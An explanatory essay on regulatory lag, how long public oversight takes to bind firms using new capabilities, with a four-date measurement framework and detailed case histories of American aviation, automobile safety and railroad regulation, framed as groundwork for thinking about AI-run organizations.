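# How long regulation takes to catch up with new corporate powers, and what that implies for AI-run organizations

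## What a regulatory lag is and how it is measured

Regulatory lag is the time between companies starting to use a new capability and public oversight being able to check it. The capability may be a machine, such as the steam locomotive, or a financial technique, such as selling shares to the public or trading swaps. Companies usually start using it under laws written for something older, and years or decades can pass before a public body can set limits and enforce them. Legal scholars call the general difficulty the "pacing problem". Packin and Bagby (2020), in *Closing the RegTech Lag Between Prospective Regulated Activity and Regulation*, measure the lag from the first detectable sign of a "regulable activity" to an effective regulatory response.

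People often confuse regulatory lag with its opposite, the time a firm spends waiting for an existing regulator's approval, as a drug company must before selling a working medicine. In a regulatory lag, the firm is already selling while the public waits for regulation. A government can reduce the lag to zero by requiring a license before anyone uses a new technology, but the wait for permission may then be very long.

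An AI-run organization is a firm or other body in which AI systems make most operating decisions, even if humans own or direct it on paper. A freight broker with two human directors qualifies if software agents set its prices, choose its carriers, settle complaints and pay the bills. It may look identical in the company register to a broker whose staff only use a chatbot to draft emails, which does not qualify. The new capability is running a business without people making its day-to-day choices. The regulatory lag would be the time between that capability coming into wide use and the first public body being able to bind the organizations that have it.

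### From a statute to an enforceable rule

A lag rarely ends on the day a law passes, because laws for technical industries mostly give regulators the authority to write rules. In the United States, a statute names a body and sets out what it may regulate. That body may be a department under a cabinet member or a regulatory commission, a permanent public body whose appointed members oversee an industry. Its officials then turn the statute's general phrases into detailed duties that a company can meet or break, a step called rulemaking. Today the agency usually publishes a draft, takes comments from firms and the public, and issues a final text. A firm that objects can sue, typically on the ground that the agency exceeded its statute or reasoned badly. The court may uphold the rule, strike it down or send it back, and judges sometimes suspend a rule while they consider it, so a lawsuit can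 add years to the lag.

The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926*, the first federal law regulating commercial aviation, is short enough to show most of these steps. In section 3, Congress told the Secretary of Commerce to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots and write air traffic rules, but left nearly all the content of those rules to him. The work went to a new Aeronautics Branch in his department rather than to a commission. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the branch's modern successor, Secretary Herbert Hoover chose the lawyer William MacCracken to lead it in August 1926. MacCracken almost at once began meeting civil and military aviation groups to draft the rules, and he issued them on 31 December.

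Congress also set rules for disputes. A pilot who lost his certificate had 20 days to ask for a public hearing. The secretary had to hold the hearing within 20 days of the request and decide within ten days of its end, or the revocation was void. The government could sue to collect the $500 civil penalty for flying without a certificate, and either side could ask for a jury on disputed facts if more than $20 was at stake. Section 12 provided that the rest of the Act would survive if a court struck down part of it.

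### Four dates and three intervals

Four dates are enough to measure a lag:

- *start of wide use* (t₁), when the capability reaches a mass market or a large share of an industry;
- *first official notice* (t₂), when a public body first documents the harm;
- *enactment* (t₃), when the main law receives its signature or final adoption;
- *effective powers* (t₄), when a public body can first issue and enforce binding orders or rules against the firms.

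The total lag is the distance from the first date to the last, and it is also the sum of the three intervals between them:

t₄ − t₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂) + (t₄ − t₃)

The terms on the right are the recognition lag, the decision lag and the implementation lag. The sum holds even if one of them is negative, as when officials raise the alarm before the technology has spread, which makes the recognition lag negative. Splitting the total matters because equal totals can have different causes. One industry may go twenty years without oversight because nobody collects injury figures, and better statistics would help there. They would not help an industry that goes unregulated for just as long because the legislature has the figures and spends eighteen years arguing.

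The split comes from economics. Milton Friedman's 1948 paper *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* divides the delay in any government measure to steady the economy through taxes, spending or money into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. The short names came later. A blog post, *The three lags on monetary policy*, calls them the recognition, legislation and implementation lags.

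Friedman's lags fit regulation closely but not exactly. He put administrative preparation, such as informing taxpayers and printing new forms, inside his second lag. His third is the time a measure already in force takes to change what people do. The implementation lag as defined above therefore falls at the end of his second lag, and his third begins at roughly the fourth date. Economists also distinguish an "inside lag" before the authority responds from an "outside lag" before the response affects the economy, as *The Importance of Stable Money* explains. In those terms, a regulatory lag is all inside lag. In aviation, for example, it ends once an official can ground an unsafe airplane, even if the accident rate may not fall for years.

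Friedman divided the lag this way because automatic responses can avoid delays that discretionary ones face. An automatic response, such as unemployment payments that rise as jobs disappear, has no recognition lag, and good design can make the lag between recognition and action negligible. A discretionary response has to wait for somebody to notice the problem and then act. Friedman allowed that the recognition lag could be negative if forecasters were good enough, but he thought their record ruled that out.

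More recently, Liu (2026) distinguished three lags in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper on robots and other machines that combine AI with a physical body. The observational lag is the time until deployment and its effects on workers' tasks become reliably visible. The institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response. The distributive lag runs from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of help for the people affected. The observational lag is close to the recognition lag, while the institutional lag includes the decision lag and possibly some or all of the implementation lag. The distributive lag can't be measured from any of the four dates, since a commission can hold full powers over a company while the workers the company displaced have received nothing.

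Liu's rule for what ends a lag is the most useful part of the paper for dating historical cases. A lag ends with a substantive response, which is one that changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not end a lag by themselves. The test for effective powers is stricter, because a formal review meets Liu's standard but may close without binding anybody. Liu also warns against looking at speed alone, because officials may respond promptly to every deployment they can see and still be far behind if firms report only a small share of deployments.

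Liu's remedy is partly similar to Friedman's automatic measures. It would set thresholds in advance, and crossing one would start a review. In a warehouse, for example, a review might begin when the operating hours of autonomous systems rise by more than 20% in a year while human hours in the affected tasks fall by more than 10%. Liu offers these numbers as illustrations and gives no evidence that they are the right ones.

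### American aviation: one law, several lags

The regulatory lag for aviation ended on 20 May 1926, when President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act. Its start is harder to date because there are four plausible starting points.

| Start of the count | Date | Time to enactment |
|---|---|---|
| The Wright brothers' first flight | December 1903 | 22 years 5 months |
| First scheduled passenger service | January 1914 | 12 years 4 months |
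| Start of US air mail | May 1918 | 8 years |
| Coolidge's aircraft board | September 1925 | 8 months |

The longest of these counts is more than thirty times the shortest, though all of them end with the signing of the same law. Someone can therefore make government look hopelessly slow by counting from 1903, or quick by counting from 1925.

October 1920 is a better candidate for the start of wide use than any of the four. That month the flying-boat company Aeromarine began a year of passenger, mail and freight flights. Aviation Week (1921) described the report covering that year as the first on commercial aviation operations ever made in the United States. The first flight, in 1903, marks an invention, and no company had yet gained any power over customers or the public. The passenger service of 1914, a flying boat between St. Petersburg and Tampa in Florida, carried one passenger at a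 time and closed within months. The government ran the air mail of 1918, so it was hardly a corporate capability.

Even 1920 is an early date for the start of wide use. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (1922), a federal research body, reported that commercial aviation had made "very little headway". It blamed the shortage of airways and landing fields and the absence of federal regulation and licensing more than any problem with the aircraft. If the committee was right, the lack of a law was holding back the growth that marks the start of the lag. On a strict reading, wide use had not begun when the law passed in 1926, so there was no lag. The same problem will arise in measuring the lag for any industry whose customers stay away until somebody vouches for its safety.

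The board of 1925 counts as official notice, but it was not the first. In 1921 the president sent Congress a special report on federal regulation of air navigation, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics' *Message from the President of the United States* (1921). That December, President Warren Harding urged Congress to create a bureau in the Department of Commerce to regulate and develop air navigation, as Aviation Week reported at the time. Coolidge's board recommended a bureau in the same department four years later. Counting the lag from 1925 therefore leaves out the earlier years when Congress had the proposal and did not pass it.

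The total lag was a little over six years, measured from October 1920 to the first regulations on 31 December 1926. The recognition lag was at most 13 months, the decision lag in Congress was at least 53 months, and the implementation lag was seven months.

Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, describes what delayed federal regulation of aviation. Several bills failed, some in the House after passing the Senate. Politicians distrusted an "aviation trust" they associated with the dismal record of aircraft production in the First World War. Defenders of states' rights feared a federal takeover, existing committees would not give up jurisdiction over their parts of the subject, and Hoover mishandled the drafting of one important bill. Industry opposition explains little of the delay. Hoover called aviation the only industry that favored its own regulation.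 Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, treats this as hyperbole but agrees that aviation's supporters wanted a federal law.

A dispute about military air power, which had little to do with passengers, broke the deadlock over rules for commercial flying. In September 1925 a navy airship, the *Shenandoah*, crashed in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell accused the administration of criminal neglect. A House inquiry seemed to be leaning toward a single department for civil and military flying, which Coolidge did not want. He appointed his own board under the banker Dwight Morrow. Its official task was to study aircraft in national defense, according to Aviation Week (1925). The board heard 99 witnesses and within months recommended keeping civil aviation separate from the military. Its members then put bills before Congress.

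Choosing the last date also requires judgment. The Act took effect at once, but Congress barred penalties for anything done in the first 90 days, and there were no regulations to enforce until December. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, owners, pilots and mechanics then had until 1 May 1927 to apply for their licenses, and those who applied in time could continue as before until 1 July. Counting to July would lengthen the implementation lag from seven months to thirteen. December 1926 is still the better choice, because the firms had binding duties from then on.

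Liu's point about coverage applies to those duties, which had gaps. As worded, the Act applied its traffic rules to every aircraft but required registration only for those in interstate or foreign commerce, so a stunt pilot selling rides within one state could go without federal registration. Congress expanded federal powers in 1934, adding the authority to compel testimony in accident inquiries and to rate airlines. In 1938, another law moved the work to a new independent agency with authority over fares, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission.

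Other countries regulated aviation sooner, but the size of their lead again depends on the choice of dates. The usual comparison sets the American Act of 1926 beside a British Act of December 1920 and a Soviet decree of 1921, which puts both countries about five years ahead. The Soviet date is weak evidence about corporate lag, because the government that issued the decree also controlled most of the aircraft. The British date is too late, because Parliament had already passed an Air Navigation Act in February 1919. The London Gazette's *Air Navigation Regulations, 1919* (1919) set out full rules on 30 April of that year, with requirements for registration, licensed pilots and airworthiness certificates for passenger aircraft, and up to six months in prison for violations. Britain adopted binding rules a little over 15 years after the first flight, and the United States took 23 years.

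Britain had no regulatory lag if we measure from the start of peacetime commercial flying. The RAF Museum's *British Civil Aviation in 1919* records that the regulations formally restored civil flying and authorized it from 1 May, the day after they were published. British airlines had to wait for the rules before they could fly.

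## Automobiles: harm blamed on drivers until 1966

The danger of cars was obvious early on. American road deaths passed 1,000 a year in 1909 and 10,000 in 1918, but Congress left car design to manufacturers until 1966, when the toll passed 50,000. The aviation bills of the 1920s had failed because of disputes over who should regulate and how. Car regulation stalled at an earlier stage, because most officials thought drivers were the problem and saw little reason to regulate manufacturers.

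The figures below come from the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026).

| Year | Registered vehicles (millions) | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 1.3 | 4,079 | 39.8 |
| 1920 | 9.2 | 12,155 | 25.5 |
| 1925 | 20.1 | 20,771 | 17.0 |
| 1930 | 26.7 | 31,204 | 15.1 |
| 1937 | 30.1 | 37,819 | 14.0 |
| 1950 | 49.2 | 33,186 | 7.2 |
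| 1961 | 76.0 | 36,285 | 4.9 |
| 1966 | 93.9 | 50,894 | 5.5 |

The early death rates are uncertain. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, nobody estimated the miles Americans drove before 1923. The council's rate for 1923 is 18.65, while the rate in the government table is 21.02.

Between 1930 and 1961, annual traffic deaths in the United States rose by only 16%, while Americans came to drive more than three and a half times as far. Deaths per mile therefore fell, and anyone who watched that rate could believe that existing policy was working. This became harder to believe after 1961, because the rate rose in four of the next five years.

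### A policy for drivers

In December 1924 Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, opened the first National Conference on Street and Highway Safety in Washington. The conference's *Report of the Committee on Traffic Control* (1924) lists eight reports that the organizers had prepared, on subjects from statistics and city planning to insurance and the motor vehicle itself. The conference's Committee on Education blamed accidents mainly on ignorance. Delegates approved stronger licensing requirements for new drivers and stricter enforcement of traffic laws, according to Transportation History's *1924* (2021). A few months later, The Spectator's *How America Is Dealing with the Careless Driver* (1925) quoted Hoover calling the reckless driver "the kernel of the present accident problem".

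This outlook lasted about four decades. Its program was called the "three Es": engineering, education and enforcement. UNC's *History of Traffic Safety Paradigms in the United States*, a summary of work by the historian Peter Norton, lists the offenders of the period as careless drivers, jaywalkers and badly designed roads. In *Four Paradigms*, Norton (2015) cautions that Americans of the 1920s did respond to the deaths rather than simply tolerating them, though not in ways that later safety experts would have recommended.

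Vehicles came into the discussion as possible causes of crashes. A list of physical causes in *The New Republic* put vehicle defects below bad weather and skidding. The safety campaigners were largely right on the narrow question of what makes cars crash. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) cites a federal survey that traced about 95% of accidents to driver error or road conditions. The survey attributed only 130 of the 5,471 crashes in its sample, or 2.4%, to the condition of the vehicle.

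But years before a careless driver crashes, the manufacturer has chosen the steering column that his chest will hit. The driver can be to blame for the crash while the manufacturer has the best chance of preventing the injury, and a policy aimed only at the party to blame will require nothing of the manufacturer.

According to the Federal Highway Administration's *President Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, the industry was also protected by the beliefs that road safety was a matter for the states and that carmakers should set their own rules. President Harry Truman told a safety conference in 1946 that Congress was not yet ready to interfere with the states, but could not stand by if the deaths went unchecked. Eight years later the federal government was promoting Safe Driving Day, 15 December 1954, which the Federal Highway Administration says was meant to be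 free of accidents.

Carmakers had a commercial reason to prefer the focus on drivers. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes an industry that supported better roads and more skilled drivers for decades while it built bigger and faster cars. Ford advertised safety features in 1956, but the model sold badly, and manufacturers dropped safety from their sales pitches.

### From crash injuries to the Act of 1966

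Research on why crashes injure people drew heavily on aviation. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived an air crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War, published a study in 1942 of people who had lived through falls of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the body can withstand enormous forces if they are spread over a wide enough area and a long enough time. Designers could therefore make a cabin protect the people inside it, as packaging protects its contents. DeHaven set up a research program at Cornell University that collected data on injuries in aircraft and, from the early 1950s, in cars.

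Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, took up the argument in "Epidemic on the Highways", a magazine article of April 1959. He stressed that ways to make cars safer were already well known. A young lawyer named Ralph Nader published a similar article the same month. In 1964 Moynihan, by then at the Labor Department, hired Nader as a part-time consultant at $50 a day.

Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, is best known for its attack on the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that he considered prone to roll over. He also accused the established safety groups of taking money from carmakers and insurers, who found it cheaper to fund them than to build safer cars. Speaking to a Senate subcommittee in February 1966, he answered the usual case against regulating manufacturers. According to Weingroff, Nader accepted that people would go on driving drunk or looking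 out of the window, but he wanted cars that would protect them anyway, along with anyone they hit.

General Motors had meanwhile hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to find something that would discredit Nader. They asked his friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether he was antisemitic. The company admitted on 9 March 1966 that it had investigated him, and its president, James Roche, apologized at a televised hearing on 22 March. Nader sued, and General Motors settled in 1970 for $425,000.

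Car safety was already on the agenda when this scandal triggered the law. The Senate hearings had begun a year earlier, and President Lyndon Johnson had sent Congress his own proposals a week before the company's admission. The scandal probably made the law stronger. The subcommittee's chief counsel predicted this when he learned that two men had followed Nader into a Senate building, and the Senate committees later toughened Johnson's proposals. The Senate passed the vehicle bill 76 to 0, and the House passed it 317 to 0. Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act on 9 September 1966.

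### How the agency turned from rules to recalls

The Act created the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Johnson chose William Haddon, a public-health physician, as its first head, and the CDC traces the systematic prevention of road injuries to him. Congress intended the agency's performance standards to go beyond existing good practice, and the agency could use them to force manufacturers to develop equipment they would not have developed by themselves.

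The first standards were more modest. Congress had ordered the agency to base them on existing standards and issue them by 31 January 1967. The new standards applied from the 1968 model year, according to *This Day In History*, though Mashaw and Harfst date two of them, on steering assemblies and door locks, to September 1968.

More ambitious rules often failed in court. NHTSA lost six of the ten rulemaking cases it fought between 1968 and 1978. Judges asked for real-world evidence that a new device was practicable before the agency could require it. Little existed because few manufacturers used the devices, which was why the agency wanted to require them. Firms could also sue before trying to comply, so the rules did not produce the evidence either.

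The longest fight was over airbags, a type of passive restraint, which protects occupants without any action on their part. NHTSA first proposed requiring passive restraints in 1969. In 1972 a court threw out most of the resulting rule because its test for passive restraints was not objective enough, but left manufacturers the option of an ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Drivers of 1974 models hated the interlock, and Congress banned the requirement that year, over the protests of safety advocates who thought interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year.

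The agency tried again with a new rule in 1977. The Reagan administration revoked it in 1981, and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that the government had not justified the revocation. Congress mandated airbags in 1991, and the requirement reached all new cars with the 1998 model year, almost three decades after NHTSA's first proposal.

Recalls were much easier to impose than rules. Courts let the agency order a recall after showing a more than trivial number of failures in a safety-related part, even if it could not identify the cause or point to a single accident. Congress expanded the agency's recall powers in 1974, the year it banned the interlock. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–70 to over 39 million in 1976–80. The central finding of *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (Mashaw and Harfst, 1990) was that the agency moved from rules, which could make every new car safer,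 to recalls, which deal with a very small share of crashes.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor, disputed that account in Senate testimony in 2013. He agreed that NHTSA's output had fallen, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in its first decade to 19 in its second. But he said the agency had kept issuing many rules, and that recalls had not increased after its court defeats. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules changed very little. They cite NHTSA's own study of the cost its standards had added to a 2001 car. About 98% of that cost came from standards already in force for 1974 models or from later improvements to two of them. Changes to the cars are better evidence of whether an agency can check an industry than a count of documents.

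### Peltzman's objection

The economist Sam Peltzman criticized the 1966 law on different grounds. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he argued that people trade safety against speed and convenience, so a driver with better protection will take more risks. He used data from 1947 to 1965 to project what the death rate would have been without the standards, then compared the projection with actual deaths up to 1972. He found no overall reduction in deaths, as fewer occupants died than projected but more pedestrians did. His comparison of states, however, did not show the same shift.

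Leon Robertson replied in 1977 that Peltzman's figures mixed cars with motorcycles and trucks, which the car standards did not cover. In 1981 he compared cars built under the standards with older ones on the same roads, and found fewer deaths among occupants without a matching rise among pedestrians. Robert Crandall and John Graham reported in 1984 that drivers seemed to offset some of the protection, but much less than all of it.

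National trends can't settle whether the 1966 law made death rates fall faster, because the result depends on the dividing year. According to Federal Highway Administration figures, the death rate per mile fell by 2.7% a year in the 41 years before 1966 and by 3.4% a year in the 41 years after. If the dividing year is 1961, before the rate turned upward, the rate fell by 3.4% a year over the previous 36 years and by only 3.0% a year over the next 36.

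According to Mashaw and Harfst, NHTSA estimated that without the safety equipment introduced since 1960, the death rate for vehicle occupants would have fallen from 4.61 per 100 million miles in 1960 to 2.18 in 2002. The actual rate in 2002 was 1.25. Nearly three quarters of the improvement would therefore have happened anyway, but the equipment prevented over 40% of the occupant deaths expected in 2002. The standards were not responsible for all of that reduction. Manufacturers had introduced every one of the 18 life-saving car technologies in the study before a standard required it, and much of the benefit came from seat belts, which prevented more deaths once state laws made people wear them. Peltzman was probably wrong that the standards saved nobody, but the number they saved is uncertain.

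### Britain's early law

Parliament regulated self-propelled road vehicles before there were cars. The Locomotive Act of 1865, which tightened a law of 1861, limited these vehicles to four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, points out that Parliament was worried about real dangers, since steam traction engines weighed up to 14 tons, frightened horses and had already killed people. Carriage operators and railway companies also lobbied for strict limits.

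The difficulty came about twenty years later, when Benz and Daimler introduced much lighter vehicles with internal combustion engines. The Act covered any road vehicle not powered by animals, so a one-ton car fell under rules meant for a traction engine. Parliament did not free cars from those rules until 1896, when it raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour. Critics have long claimed that Britain lost its lead in carmaking because of the delay, but Lindsey reports this as an opinion and does not try to prove it. The 1865 law responded to known accidents with traction engines but came too early for cars, and the lag that mattered was the decade or so that Parliament took to correct it.

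### The four dates for American cars

- *Start of wide use*: 1913, the first year with more than a million registered vehicles.
- *First official notice*: December 1924, when Hoover's conference met.
- *Enactment*: 9 September 1966.
- *Effective powers*: 1968, when the first standards took effect.

The total lag was 55 years: about 11 years of recognition lag, 42 of decision lag and two of implementation lag. Counting from 1920, when nine million vehicles were on the road, would shorten the total to 48 years.

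The date of first notice is the most doubtful, because the conference documented deaths without treating car design as a main cause. A House subcommittee under Kenneth Roberts of Alabama heard evidence on design in 1956. Counting from that year makes the recognition lag 43 years and the decision lag ten. The 1956 date fits the history better, because officials had known for decades how many people were dying, but Congress could not act on unsafe design until somebody showed that design was part of the cause.

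## Railroads to 1887: authority at the wrong level of government

Shippers were complaining about railroad freight rates by the mid-1850s, and several states passed strict laws in the early 1870s, but a state could not regulate the part of a journey outside its borders. Congress could have regulated the whole journey but did not pass a law to do so until 1887. Congress was also slow to regulate cars, but that was because most officials blamed drivers for road deaths.

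### State companies on interstate routes

Most American railroad companies held a state charter, which gave them legal existence and often specified their routes and prices. *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation* (Kanazawa and Noll, 1994) explains why these charters were hard to change. In 1819 the Supreme Court ruled in the *Dartmouth College* case that a charter was a contract between the state and the corporation. A state could revise it without the company's consent only if the charter or the state constitution reserved the right to do so. Iowa added such a clause to its constitution in 1857, but until 1877 a new clause gave a state no power over railroads chartered before the clause was adopted.

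As the network grew, a farmer could send grain from Illinois to New York under a single contract, and no state along the route could regulate the whole trip. A state that set low rates also risked losing railroad investment to its neighbors, according to Poole and Rosenthal's *Congress and Railroad Regulation* (1994).

The Constitution gave Congress power over commerce among the states, but the prevailing opinion was that Congress could not regulate companies with state charters without infringing the rights of the states. This belief survived the Civil War. The Baltimore and Ohio Railroad refused to connect with other lines in Baltimore, so in April 1861 a Massachusetts regiment on its way to defend Washington had to march through the city to change trains. Four soldiers died in a clash with a hostile crowd, but Congress took no action against the railroad.

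### Short hauls, rebates and pools

A railroad could charge more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same track. Competition kept rates down between the big Midwestern cities and the Atlantic ports, where shippers could choose among several railroads and, when the waterways were open, barges. Most farming towns had one railroad and no navigable water, so shippers there could avoid high rates only by hauling goods by wagon to a river or a rival line.

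The U.S. Supreme Court case *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886) illustrates the practice. The Wabash company charged $39 to carry 26,000 pounds of freight from Peoria, Illinois, to New York City, or 15 cents per 100 pounds. It charged $65, or 25 cents per 100 pounds, for the same weight and class of freight from Gilman, which is 86 miles closer to New York on the same line. According to Oxford University Press's *Wabash Railway v. Illinois*, competition could push long-haul rates below the cost of running the trains, and railroads made up the difference on short hauls.

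Railroads also gave favored customers refunds, called rebates, often in secret. A large shipper could demand a rebate that its smaller competitors would not get. Independent oil refiners in Pittsburgh, under pressure from John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, were among those who wanted Congress to ban rebates.

In a pool, competing railroads divided the traffic or revenue on a route so that none would gain by cutting rates. *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast, 1987) notes that nearly all long-haul markets had cartels, but that these were only partly successful and rates often swung widely.

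### What the states tried

The Ohio and Pennsylvania senates investigated the railroads in 1866 and 1867. Massachusetts set up a railroad commission in 1869 that could look into complaints and publish recommendations. It could not order a company to lower a rate, and depended on publicity and the companies' willingness to listen.

Midwestern farmers wanted binding limits. Many belonged to the Grange, a national farmers' association, and the rate laws of Illinois, Iowa, Wisconsin and Minnesota became known as the Granger laws. Illinois acted first. Its 1870 constitution provided for railroad regulation and led to the first permanent state agency for economic regulation. The Illinois legislature also banned charging as much for a short haul as for a longer one, with penalties of up to $5,000. Iowa's legislature set rates itself in an act of March 1874, which sorted railroads into three classes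 and capped passenger fares at 3, 3.5 and 4 cents a mile, according to a court report in Federal Cases.

Opponents of these laws argued that nobody would build railroads if a state could cut their rates afterwards. Illinois held a separate vote on each of nine articles of its constitution, and Kanazawa and Noll used the county results to see who favored regulation. Rural areas supported it overwhelmingly, but support was weaker in counties that still had no railroad, where some voters evidently took the opponents' argument seriously. They found no sign that regulation slowed railroad investment in Illinois once it was in force. Wisconsin fared worse with its stricter law and repealed it in 1876, hoping to revive construction.

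The companies also went to court. In *Munn v. Illinois*, a Chicago grain warehouse firm argued that a legal limit on its storage charges took its property without due process of law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument on 1 March 1877, holding that a state could regulate private property "clothed with a public interest". In short rulings issued with *Munn*, it also upheld the railroad laws and held that a state could regulate any railroad whose charter did not specifically exempt it. Kanazawa and Noll consider these rulings more important than *Munn* because they removed most of the protection that old charters had given.

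*Munn* also seemed to settle whether a state could regulate a business whose trade crossed its borders. The Court said that Illinois could regulate its warehouses even if this indirectly affected commerce outside the state, at least until Congress acted. But it added that a state might someday interfere too much with interstate commerce.

### Thirteen years of bills

Congress had begun to consider federal regulation three years before *Munn*. A Senate committee reported on transportation routes to the coast in 1874, and that March the House held its first recorded votes on railroad rates. The table shows the main votes from then until 1887, using the counts in Poole and Rosenthal.

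| Date | Chamber and bill | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1874 | House, McCrary bill | 121–115 | Senate never debated it |
| December 1878 | House, Reagan bill | 139–104 | No law |
| June 1882 | House, motion to take the Reagan bill out of committee | 121–78 | Short of the required two thirds |
| January 1885 | House, Reagan bill | 161–75 | No agreement with the Senate |
| February 1885 | Senate, Cullom bill | 43–12 | No agreement with the House |
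| May 1886 | Senate, Cullom bill | 47–4 | Negotiation with the House |
| July 1886 | House, Reagan bill | 192–41 | Negotiation with the Senate |
| January 1887 | Senate, compromise bill | 43–15 | Passed |
| January 1887 | House, compromise bill | 219–41 | Passed |

The McCrary bill would have created a federal board to set maximum rates. Its sponsor was an Iowa Republican, but many eastern Republicans voted against it. The Senate, where Republicans held a 54 to 19 majority, never brought it to the floor.

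Democrats then took over the cause. A Pittsburgh congressman, James Hopkins, introduced a bill against rebates on behalf of the independent oil refiners. John Reagan of Texas, who had been postmaster general of the Confederacy, reworked it in 1878 and promoted it for the next decade. Reagan himself had believed that federal regulation was unconstitutional until *Munn* changed his mind. Doubts about federal authority can therefore explain much of the delay before 1877 but not the next ten years, when the main disagreement was about how strict the law should be.

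Reagan wanted Congress to ban the worst practices outright and let shippers enforce the bans in court. Shelby Cullom, an Illinois Republican who led a Senate inquiry in 1885, preferred a commission with discretion to judge each case. His first bill allowed pools and had only a weak rule on short hauls.

A dispute over race nearly defeated the House bill in December 1884. James O'Hara, a Black congressman from North Carolina, proposed a ban on racial discrimination in passenger service, and the House adopted it 134 to 97. Poole and Rosenthal think that O'Hara may have been sincere, but that many Republicans supported the amendment because it would drive southern Democrats to vote against the whole bill. Reagan's side saved the bill with a substitute allowing "separate but equal" facilities, which passed 132 to 124. The Senate later struck that language.

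### The *Wabash* ruling

Illinois had prosecuted the Wabash company over its rates from Peoria and Gilman. In *Wabash, St. Louis & Pacific Railway Co. v. People* (1883), the Illinois Supreme Court disclaimed any authority over commerce in other states. The court assumed that the company charged proportionally for every part of the journey, then applied Illinois law to the part inside Illinois. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, only 23 miles of the trip from Gilman were in the state.

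On 25 October 1886 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this solution. It held that a shipment from Illinois to New York under one contract was interstate commerce from beginning to end, and that only Congress could regulate it. State laws on such shipments were void even if Congress had done nothing. Illinois could still regulate a shipment from Cairo to Chicago, which never left the state. The justices admitted that the language of *Munn* could support the Illinois court's reading, but denied that they had ever meant to let states regulate interstate shipments.

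*Wabash* therefore left through shipments without state regulation, and no federal commission existed to take over. Private lawsuits were still possible, but *The Rise of the Interstate Commerce Commission* (Wyman, 1915) points out that they had not been a real check on the railroads. President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on 4 February 1887, 102 days after the ruling.

Both chambers had already passed bills by the end of July, before *Wabash*, although the timing makes the ruling look like the trigger and textbooks often treat it that way. In *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, Poole and Rosenthal (1993) conclude from the debates that some law was coming anyway, and they quote the historian Gabriel Kolko to the same effect. *Wabash* may still have helped, because both chambers had also passed bills in 1885 and then failed to agree. After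 the ruling, another failure would have left interstate shippers without even the state laws.

### What the Act required and what it left out

The Act combined Reagan's prohibitions with Cullom's commission. Rates had to be "reasonable and just", and railroads could not discriminate between shippers or give undue preference to particular places. Congress banned pools and required railroads to publish their rates. Under section 4, a railroad could not charge more for a short haul than for a longer one in the same direction that included it. The new five-member Interstate Commerce Commission could investigate railroads and hear complaints.

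Congress did not define a reasonable rate, and it gave the commission no clear power to set one until the Hepburn Act of 1906. The commission also had to ask a court to enforce its orders. Section 4 of the 1887 Act applied only "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions", a phrase added while the two chambers were settling their differences. According to Wyman, the drafters probably did not realize how much it would weaken the rule. The Act left traffic within a state to that state and covered ships only if a railroad controlled them.

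### Who wanted the Act

The traditional account credits farmers with bringing about federal railroad regulation, since their Granger laws had shown what regulation could do. The historian Lee Benson argued in 1955 that merchants, especially in New York, led the push and farmers followed. Farmers had, however, joined a campaign for fairer rates in the mid-Atlantic states as early as 1858. Kolko argued in 1965 that the railroads themselves wanted federal regulation, because their pools kept collapsing and a federal commission might stop the rate wars.

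Kolko's account does not easily explain the ban on pools, the railroads' main tool for ending rate wars. Yet long-haul rates did rise after 1887, and Gilligan and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require a cartel. Suppose a railroad carries 100 carloads from Peoria at $39 each and 100 from Gilman at $65, earning $10,400. Cutting the Peoria rate by a dollar costs it $100 in revenue from its existing customers there. If it must charge both towns the same rate, each dollar cut costs it $200, so it has less reason to compete for Peoria's long-haul traffic. It could instead charge both towns $52, raising Peoria's rate and lowering Gilman's, and still earn $10,400 if no customers left.

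The researchers then looked at share prices around the time of the Act and found gains for short-haul shippers and for some railroads, mainly those with a lot of short-haul traffic and little exposure to farmer-influenced state regulation. They found no evidence that the Act helped railroads cooperate. Their *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989) describes the law as a bargain between these interests, shaped by committees and the need for a majority in both chambers. As evidence they used two House votes: the choice between the Reagan and Cullom bills on 30 July 1886 and final passage in January 1887. They tried to predict each member's vote from his district's economy, including its railroad capital, railroad profits and farmland values.

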